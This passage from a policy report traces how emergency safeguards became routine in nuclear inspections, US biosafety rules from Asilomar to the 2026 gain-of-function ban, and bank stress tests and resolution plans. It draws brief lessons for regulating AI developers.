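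Syria looked like an obvious third case for a special inspection, but the agency did not request one. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later identified as a nearly finished reactor. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and refused further access after they found traces of processed uranium. Some American officials and outside experts called for a special inspection, but Syria would probably have refused, and by then there was little left to see. Several board members also resented that Israel had bombed the site before anyone told the inspectors about it. In 2011 the agency concluded without a special inspection that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

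Special inspections have become hard for the IAEA to request partly because they are so unusual. Governments understand a request as an accusation, so the agency needs strong evidence and political support before making one, and the government that receives it has good reason to treat it as hostile. The longer the agency goes without making a request, the more dramatic the next one becomes. Later directors also learned from North Korea's response that a refusal can leave the agency worse off.

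The IAEA therefore widened its routine access instead. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement its board approved in 1997, governments declare far more of their nuclear activity, including research and uranium mines. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They do not have to state a suspicion to visit these sites. They make these visits regularly, and few people outside the agency hear about them.

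The Additional Protocol is the strongest nuclear example of tougher inspections becoming routine. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to places that inspectors could once enter only by coming close to accusing a government of cheating, and it is now in force in more than 140 countries. But the protocol is voluntary, so the governments that worried inspectors most could stay out or leave. North Korea and Assad's Syria never brought it into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Routine access may therefore work best in the countries that have the least to hide. AI regulators would have the same problem if wider inspections applied only to developers that agreed to them.

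The treaty banning chemical weapons has an even stronger reserve power. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, although inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants.

The IAEA's power to formally request access to undeclared places may be useful even when it isn't used. Some governments have let inspectors into such places voluntarily, perhaps to avoid a formal request. Some may also have decided against cheating because they feared one, though nobody could observe this. But North Korea and Syria suggest that the threat of a request is weak against a determined government. Financial regulators also have strong powers that they hesitate to use.

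The European Commission could run into this problem with its powers over AI. If it evaluates a developer's model only after a scandal, each evaluation will look like an accusation, and the company will fight it. If it evaluates some models every year, including a few chosen at random, its staff will get practice and companies will have less reason to take offence. Recalls could not be made routine in this way, because they always harm the company. Davis-Besse offers a more useful lesson for that power. The Commission could state beforehand what evidence would be enough for a recall, so that its staff do not end up demanding proof of a disaster while a company asks for six more weeks.

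## How biosecurity rules became routine

The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s did not know whether their experiments were dangerous at all. People who work on AI are closer to that position than to that of nuclear engineers, who knew from the start that a reactor could melt. The biologists adopted safeguards out of alarm, and within a few years these had become routine paperwork. Since 2011, new alarms have repeatedly led to changes in the requirements.

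### From a moratorium to a form

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. Early experimenters copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. In July 1974, eleven researchers published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment until the dangers were clearer. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since nobody had fallen ill. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), every laboratory observed the moratorium.

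In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most experiments could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks and showers. A few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, would have to wait. The participants wanted precautions to be strict at first, then tightened or relaxed as evidence came in.

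The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Each institution needed a biosafety committee to review its researchers' plans. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980.

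NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, avoided legislation because he thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily than a law and NIH could revise them faster, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also funds. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have licensed researchers or banned the work until experts had assessed it. None passed. The guidelines may have reduced demand for a law, as critics of presenting safeguards as routine would expect, but within a few years the evidence had made a strict law look unnecessary anyway.

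At first NIH struggled to relax its rules. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. NIH added a procedure in December 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that NIH then relaxed the rules for a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. In January 1980 it eased the precautions for many experiments with the strain and let many of the researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted work with the strain from the guidelines.

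By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, wanted to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a proposal that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### A success at loosening rules

Many scientists consider this history a model for handling an uncertain danger. By 1995 researchers had carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and some high schools were teaching the technique. Berg and Singer credit officials who were willing to start with strict rules and relax them as knowledge grew. Walters estimates that the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. Several towns around Boston added their own rules, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that this local regulation enabled the biotechnology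 industry to operate rather than holding it back.

Other accounts are less flattering. Fredrickson complained that the early restrictions made it harder to find out how large the risks were. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and international competition, and not only new evidence, did much to weaken the controls. Even Paul Berg, who led the call for the moratorium, had doubts at the height of the controversy. According to *Distillations* magazine, when he was asked on television in March 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, he said he didn't know.

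The history of recombinant DNA is good evidence that a routine system can respond to what scientists learn. But after 1976 nearly all the important changes loosened the rules. Rules are easier to loosen than to tighten because the people who have to follow them want them loosened, and in this case many of those people advised NIH on what the rules should be. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the same committees would have tightened the rules if gene splicing had turned out to be dangerous.

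This history also weakens the case for presenting AI safeguards as routine without first raising alarm. The biosecurity rules began strict because of a moratorium, and the researchers who asked for it were proposing to stop some of their own work. They belonged to a small field that depended on public money and did not yet have an industry. Frontier AI developers have investors and rivals, so they would lose much more from a voluntary pause.

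### Bird flu and the funding pause

Research that makes dangerous pathogens spread more easily was a harder test of biosecurity rules. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, working separately with NIH money, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Supporters hoped the work would help prevent a pandemic by helping them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that a laboratory accident could start one.

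Funding reviewers and biosafety committees had let both projects go ahead. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, a panel of outside experts, considered the projects only when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 it advised the journals to leave out important details, but it reversed that advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. Meanwhile, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

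The publicity led to a new policy within months. From March 2012, federal agencies had to check their projects for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could readily misuse. The policy listed seven kinds of experiment and fifteen pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to make similar checks.

Laboratory accidents led to the next step. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to anthrax that a laboratory had failed to kill. In July someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, if they were likely to make the flu, SARS or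 MERS viruses more dangerous.

None of the accidents had involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they drew attention to lab safety when opponents of that research already had a demand ready. The opponents had formed the Cambridge Working Group that same July. Local committees had never asked for anything like the pause that followed, which stopped 21 projects, although NIH later made exceptions for ten.

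### Three reviews in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A panel of officials from across the department would weigh the benefits and dangers of a proposal before NIH could fund it. By early 2023 NIH had sent the panel just three projects.

One reason was that the funding agency decided which projects to refer, so the people who wanted to support an experiment also judged whether it needed further review. The definition was also narrow. It generally applied only if the starting pathogen was already likely to be highly contagious and highly dangerous, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticised the test for referral, which was whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen.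 The health department had never explained what the phrase meant.

The number may be low for less worrying reasons. After the 2014 pause, few scientists may have wanted to propose such experiments, and the prospect of a review may have put off others. But NIH published little about the projects it chose not to refer, so outsiders could not tell whether the rules were discouraging these experiments or letting them escape review.

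NIH staff decided that one project, which later became notorious, did not need the special review. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit whose partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology worked on bat coronaviruses. Staff told EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The health department's inspector general found that the relevant progress report had arrived almost two years late and that NIH had been slow to follow up. This is a clear case of decoupling, because the safeguard existed on paper but depended on a report that nobody treated as urgent.

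In early 2023, the biosecurity advisory board recommended a much wider review. It wanted the rules to cover any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, even if the starting strain was mild. It also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and to combine the review with the older dual-use policy. In May 2024, the government adopted many of these ideas in a new policy, which was to take effect a year later.

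This is the best example in this history of a routine body helping to tighten the rules. In January 2020, before the pandemic reached most countries, the government asked the board to consider how open the reviews should be. It did not ask the board to examine the whole system until February 2022, after two years of COVID-19 and angry hearings in Congress. The board supplied most of the content of the stricter rules, but the pandemic seems to have created the demand for them.

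### A ban made from a checklist

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House had recently endorsed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. About 40 projects were on hold in 2025, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule about engineered pandemics.

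The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body. It also keeps the 2025 suspension in force until agencies have issued their instructions and the review system is working. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue most of those instructions, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. An emergency suspension that should have lasted four months has therefore become a fairly settled part of the system.

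The policy uses alarming language, but the daily work it creates is compliance. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the ban, and a university official must certify the declaration. Staff take training every year. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These rules are far stricter than the earlier system, but much of the process would be familiar to people with long experience of biosafety paperwork.

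The 2026 policy defines the research it bans by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, which closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 dual-use policy. Experiments on the 2012 list needed closer review, but now they cannot receive federal money if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences". That may help to explain the tuberculosis projects, since making bacteria resistant to a drug is a common way to study how resistance arises. Routine rules had given officials a ready definition when they wanted to act, but it was designed to start a discussion, and a list that works well for that purpose may cover too much when used for a ban.

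Two scientists who disagree about the danger have both complained about the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

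In a less noticed improvement over the 2017 system, the new review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not dangerous, though it is not required to audit any. The main puzzle under the earlier system was the missing reviews, and such audits could have shown whether NIH was overlooking projects it should have referred. AI regulators could copy this by checking some of the models that developers have classed as low-risk.

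The funding ban still leaves large gaps. Like the 1976 guidelines, it works through federal funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. It also exempts purely computational research, including designing new organisms on a computer, unless a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. The White House plans to create a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

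### What the local committees do

After the early 1980s, local biosafety committees did most of the everyday oversight. Evidence of how well they do it is thin and mostly critical. In a 2008 evaluation, Margaret Race and Edward Hammond examined committees' records and judged the system inadequate for overseeing high-containment laboratories. Hammond was not a neutral observer, because he ran the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons. But in 2007 his requests for documents revealed that Texas A&M University had failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the government's list of controlled agents. The CDC then halted the university's work with all such agents, and the university later paid a million dollars.

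Even when a committee works as intended, the funder may not know about an experiment. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the original COVID-19 virus with part of the Omicron variant. Their committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment. But officials at the NIH institute that had supported the group said they learned of it from news reports. The university replied that it had followed the rules and had not needed the institute's permission. The altered virus killed 80 percent of the infected mice, fewer than the original strain did. There was no accident, but the case shows how hard it would be for a national regulator to notice a pattern across hundreds of committees.

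The committees' remit is also outdated. The existing guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic DNA because that was what people feared in 1974. They do not require a committee to review work with an unmodified natural pathogen, however deadly. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover biological hazards in general and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions would have to report every incident, including potential exposures, in laboratories at the two highest containment levels. NIH also proposed standard templates for incident reports and committee minutes, which would make it easier to compare institutions. Comments closed in October, and the proposal is still a draft.

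NIH took about fifty years to propose replacing a trigger it chose when gene splicing was new. An AI law that defines dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them could become outdated much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing.

### Responsibility or enforcement

Many biologists would rather strengthen what they call a "culture of responsibility" than add rules. Scientists understand their experiments better than inspectors do, and no list can anticipate every hazard. The Asilomar participants likewise left each investigator responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed extra precautions. Harsh rules may also lead people to hide mistakes. A researcher who could lose five years of funding over an unexpected result has a strong reason to describe it as something else.

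Supporters of enforceable rules reply that relying on scientists' sense of responsibility works worst when their careers depend on continuing the research. The advisory board published guidance on strengthening the culture of responsibility in September 2011, the same month that Fouchier described his ferret experiment at a conference in Malta. Fouchier considered himself responsible and believed the work would save lives. People disagreed about how much danger the public should accept, and a code of conduct for scientists cannot settle that question.

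In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Lalitha Sundaram objects to treating the governance of science as a choice between top-down control and freedom for researchers. The biosafety system has relied on both. The moratorium worked without penalties, and the guidelines lasted partly because NIH could withdraw a grant. The 2017 review was the weakest arrangement because it looked like an enforceable rule but left the first and most important decision to the agency funding the work.

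### No agreed disaster

Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Many virologists think it came from infected animals, citing the early cases around a market in Wuhan. The CIA said in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the information the group needed. NIH maintains that the viruses in the EcoHealth experiments it funded were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source.

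No pandemic has been conclusively tied to a failure of the American rules. The flu strain that reappeared in 1977 probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but most likely one in China or the Soviet Union. Still, the lack of a proven disaster is only weak evidence that the rules work, as a run of clean audits would be for AI safeguards.

The 2025 order shows that a political shock can tighten rules before anyone has established what went wrong. Even proof that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan would provide little evidence about American biosafety committees, which had no authority there. NIH influenced the Wuhan institute mainly through grant conditions and a progress report that arrived late.

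## How financial crisis safeguards became routine

Banks failed in 2008, and the safeguards that followed have been tested twice since, in the 2020 pandemic and the 2023 bank failures. Banking is therefore a good case for studying whether safeguards created in an emergency still work after years as routine filings. Regulators use stress tests to check whether a bank could survive a hypothetical recession, and resolution plans to prepare for closing a failing bank without causing a panic. The countercyclical capital buffer lets regulators raise banks' capital requirements in good times and lower them in bad ones.

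### The test that calmed investors

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of $100 and debts of $95 has $5 of capital, so a loss of more than $5 makes it insolvent. In early 2009 investors could not tell how much capital the large American banks would have left after their mortgage losses, and they assumed the worst.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested the 19 largest banks. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time and describes the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Supervisors estimated how much each bank would lose in a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and published the results for each bank. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital and had six months to raise it. Nine raised it from private sources. By November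 the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Barr gives much of the credit to the public money behind the test. The Treasury was ready to supply any capital that private investors would not, and taxpayers already had a stake in 18 of the 19 institutions. Investors could therefore learn that a bank was short of capital without concluding that it would collapse. An AI regulator has no such remedy, since money would not make a dangerous model safe. Announcing that ten models had failed a test might frighten people more than it reassured them.

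### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Congress made stress tests a regular duty in 2010. The Federal Reserve now invents a severe recession, in which unemployment normally reaches at least 10 percent, and uses its own models to estimate what would happen to each bank. For years it could also block a bank's payments to shareholders for poor planning, even if the bank had enough capital. In 2014 it rejected five banks' plans, four of them for this reason. Banks complained that these judgments were subjective, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped rejecting plans on this ground and adopted a formula.

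The formula sets a minimum for a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Every large bank needs 4.5 percent. On top of that it needs a "stress capital buffer", equal to the fall in its ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and never less than 2.5 percent. The very largest banks also have a surcharge. The bank in this example is invented and has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, which stay constant during the test:

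| Step | Billions of dollars | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before the test | 120 | 12.0% |
| Losses in the imaginary recession | −50 | −5.0% |
| Income during the same period | +20 | +2.0% |
| Capital at the lowest point | 90 | 9.0% |
| Fall in capital | 30 | 3.0% |
| Planned dividends for one year | 4 | 0.4% |
| Stress capital buffer (fall plus dividends) | 34 | 3.4% |
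| Basic requirement | 45 | 4.5% |
| Surcharge | 15 | 1.5% |
| **Total requirement** | **94** | **9.4%** |

The bank has $26 billion more capital than it needs. If its capital drops below $94 billion, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The Federal Reserve doesn't have to declare an emergency or accuse the bank of anything first.

In the June 2026 test, 32 banks had hypothetical losses of nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). This was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Under the formula, a bank whose ratio fell by 1.6 points would stay at the 2.5 percent minimum unless its planned dividends exceeded 0.9 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The test could therefore become somewhat harder without changing how much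 capital a bank at the minimum needs.

### How banks learned the test

The results soon became easy to predict. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) examined four rounds of tests and found that, for banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. They worried that the tests were becoming less informative, and recommended more varied scenarios. The predictability was partly harmless. American Banker's *The Fed stress tests have become too predictable* reports that both the banks' balance sheets and the Federal Reserve's models had settled down by then, and a bank whose business has not changed should get a similar result. But testing banks against a similar recession every year is unlikely to expose new weaknesses.

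Banks also found ways to improve their test results without becoming safer. Barr describes how some bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. In the example above, a hedge worth $5 billion in the test's imaginary recession would cut the requirement from $94 billion to $89 billion, and the bank could pay the difference to its shareholders. In a real downturn, the hedge would soon become too expensive to renew. Supervisors had discretion as well as a formula, so they were eventually able to deal with the practice.

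The worst precedent is an earlier stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American housing finance. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstruct what went wrong. The companies' regulator spent almost a decade developing the test and put it into force in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies passed comfortably for 24 consecutive quarters. In September 2008 the government took them over, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

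The regulator had estimated its mortgage model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards changed greatly. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The housing crash in the regulator's test was also too mild. House prices in the test rose for the first ten quarters and then fell 11 percent, while actual prices fell 18 percent. Frame and colleagues calculate that an updated model with extra information, such as credit scores, would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the test had also used a housing crash as bad as the real one, the updated model would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006.

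One possible reason for the neglect is that the law required the regulator to publish the entire model, so any important change meant another slow round of paperwork. Frame and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, but it became the main historical warning in a dispute over whether the Federal Reserve should publish its own test.

### Whether to publish the test

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should let the public comment on the models and scenarios that determine banks' capital requirements. Their complaint was reasonable in principle, since a bank that must hold billions of dollars more because of a model would want to check it for mistakes, and large yearly swings in the requirements make planning difficult.

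The Federal Reserve gave the banks most of what they wanted. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and take comments on them. In February 2026 it announced that it would keep the existing buffers until 2027, so that new ones could reflect those comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). The June test therefore did not change any bank's requirement. The board approved the final rules six to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will ask for comments every year, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, reports that the Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level.

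Averaging also delays the buffer's response to changes in risk. Suppose the bank in the example takes more risks, and the fall in its ratio rises from 3 points one year to 5 the next. Its buffer will reflect a fall of only 4 points, so for a year it can hold $10 billion less capital than the latest test implies. A bank that becomes safer must likewise wait for the full reduction in its buffer. Adriana Kugler, then a Federal Reserve governor, voted for the averaging proposal in 2025 but acknowledged that it would rely on outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

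Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) is the clearest official complaint that a safeguard is becoming too routine. He feared that the stress test would become an "ossified exercise" that provided "illusory comfort". In his view, banks would use the comment process to object to anything that raised their capital requirements but would not point out risks the models underestimated, so the comments would push requirements down. Banks would also move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and several might choose the same ones. They would spend less on understanding their own risks and hold less capital above the minimum, because a predictable test leaves fewer surprises to prepare for. If publishing the models proved a mistake, the Federal Reserve could not reverse the disclosure.

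Barr calculated that three of the proposed model changes alone would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in recent tests. The Federal Reserve expected another change to how it estimates banks' income to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

In February 2026 Barr argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the stagnation had already begun, since the buffers were frozen at "outdated levels", but a freeze during a change of rules is weak evidence of permanent decline. The Federal Reserve will also have a chance to revise its models every year, an advantage over the regulator that left its mortgage model unchanged. The promised public scrutiny has been modest so far. The Federal Reserve received five comments on the proposed 2026 scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026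 Stress Test Scenarios*.

Barr would separate stress tests from capital requirements. Ordinary rules would set most of each bank's requirement, and supervisors could then run several unpublished scenarios a year to look for problems. Feldberg and Metrick (2019), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, had similarly wanted "peacetime" tests to focus on learning about new risks, and warned against using them to force rapid changes in one bank's capital. The drawback is that a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement, so supervisors would have to be willing to act on it.

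AI regulators will face a harder version of this choice. If they publish their test questions, developers can point out bad ones but can also train models to answer them. A regulator could instead publish what developers must do, including which test result blocks a release, while keeping the questions secret and changing them often.

### Living wills and the failures of 2023

A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how the authorities could close a bank or break it up. It identifies the services that customers and other banks could not do without, such as payments, and the companies within the group that provide them. It also sets out which parts a buyer could take over, how staff and computer systems would keep working, and where the group would find cash in the first few days. The largest banks also have to issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, known as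 a bail-in, so that investors rather than taxpayers replace the lost capital.

These filings can have consequences well before a crisis. In April 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five large banks. That December they found Wells Fargo's revised plan still inadequate and barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries until it fixed the plan. They accepted its next version four months later.

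But when banks failed in March 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic improvised. Silicon Valley Bank in California had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022. On 9 March its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the next day regulators closed it. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. American law normally requires the deposit insurer to choose the option that costs its fund least, which could have left those depositors with losses. Congress had created an exception in 1991, to be kept in reserve for dangers to the financial system as a whole. On 12 March the government used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York.

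In a speech quoted in Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, pointed out that regulators had not considered these banks important to the whole system before they failed, so the banks had lighter rules, including for planning. A review by the Financial Stability Board (2023), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised the question of whether more banks should have to plan. Silicon Valley Bank had also not taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, which it was due to take for the first time in 2024. It might well have passed, because the main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates, while the bank lost money because rates rose.

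Credit Suisse was a much harder test of the plans, because it was one of about thirty banks that regulators consider most important worldwide and had been preparing for years. On 15 March the Swiss regulator, FINMA, and the central bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government announced that UBS would take it over. Under the resolution plan, the authorities would have turned more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares and kept the bank running under new management. Instead, the government issued emergency legislation that guaranteed loans from the central bank and let the merger go ahead without a shareholder vote. FINMA also cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, although shareholders received 3 billion francs in UBS shares. In 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds had been unlawful,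 and FINMA appealed.

The Financial Stability Board nevertheless considered the preparations a success because they gave the Swiss "an executable alternative to the solution that they deemed preferable", as quoted by Reuters journalist Jones. The board accepted that carrying out such a plan would probably still require public money. FINMA's December 2023 review also maintained that the plan had been ready. Both bodies had reasons to defend the plan, since the board wrote the international standard for such plans and FINMA had spent years preparing this one.

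Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. According to Carstens's speech *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*, carried by The Asian Banker, the authorities judged a merger less disruptive, although the plan would have imposed losses on more investors and needed less public support. A parliamentary commission concluded in December 2024 that years of mismanagement had brought the bank down and that the authorities had prevented a global crisis. It criticised the slow introduction of a public guarantee for emergency loans, which the government had to create by decree during the run.

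The plan was therefore probably usable, but nobody wanted to be the first to use it. No country had bailed in a bank of that size, and the Swiss could not learn from any document how markets would react the next morning. The plan may still have helped by giving the government an alternative if UBS withdrew. AI regulators can reduce this kind of doubt more easily, because although nobody can practise a bail-in on a working bank, a developer can switch off a model for an hour at a quiet time and find out which hospitals or payment systems depend on it.

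Supervisors had also seen both banks' weaknesses long before the panic. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them serious. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times the usual number for similar banks. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, according to Central Banking's *Financial Stability*. As at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the regular checks found the problem, but the people in charge were slow to take drastic action. FINMA had no power to fine banks, and asked for it after Credit Suisse failed.

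The failure created demand for stricter rules, but legislation was slow to follow. Three and a half years later, the upper house of the Swiss parliament had backed tougher capital requirements for UBS, Central Banking reported, but they were not yet law.

### A buffer for good times

Bank losses seem least likely when the economy is booming, which is also when banks lend most carelessly. The countercyclical capital buffer lets a regulator add a capital requirement in those years, usually up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, and remove it when the financial system comes under stress. For the bank in the earlier example, each percentage point equals $10 billion of capital. Banks normally get a year's notice of an increase, while a cut applies immediately and frees capital for lending.

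Britain has used this power both to raise and to lower its buffer. The Bank of England announced a 0.5 percent buffer in 2016, cancelled it after the Brexit vote, and raised the rate to 1 percent by late 2018. It cut the rate to zero on 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. By July 2023 the rate was 2 percent, and it was still 2 percent in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026). Sweden and Norway had reached 2.5 percent before the pandemic, cut their rates in March 2020, and later raised them again. Germany and France also raised theirs in 2023.

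The Federal Reserve adopted a framework for the countercyclical buffer in 2016 but had never set the rate above zero by the end of 2025. It planned to raise the rate only when risks to the financial system were "meaningfully above normal". In March 2019 its governors voted four to one to keep the rate at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. The majority could reasonably argue that stress tests and surcharges already made large American banks hold a lot of capital, so a zero rate does not mean that these banks held less than British ones. But when the pandemic came a year later, the United States had no buffer to release.

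The difference depends partly on what each regulator treats as normal. The Bank of England regards 2 percent as its neutral setting, so banks have to hold the buffer even when nobody sees unusual danger. American regulators would be announcing that something was wrong if they raised theirs, much as a special nuclear inspection amounts to an accusation. A similar AI rule could set a waiting period before every major release and let the regulator shorten it for models with good evidence of safety. The regulator could then keep the full wait without declaring a danger.

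However, a regular buffer does not protect other rules from lobbying. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' overall capital from 14 to 13 percent, while warning of growing risks. The banking industry had lobbied for looser rules, according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*.

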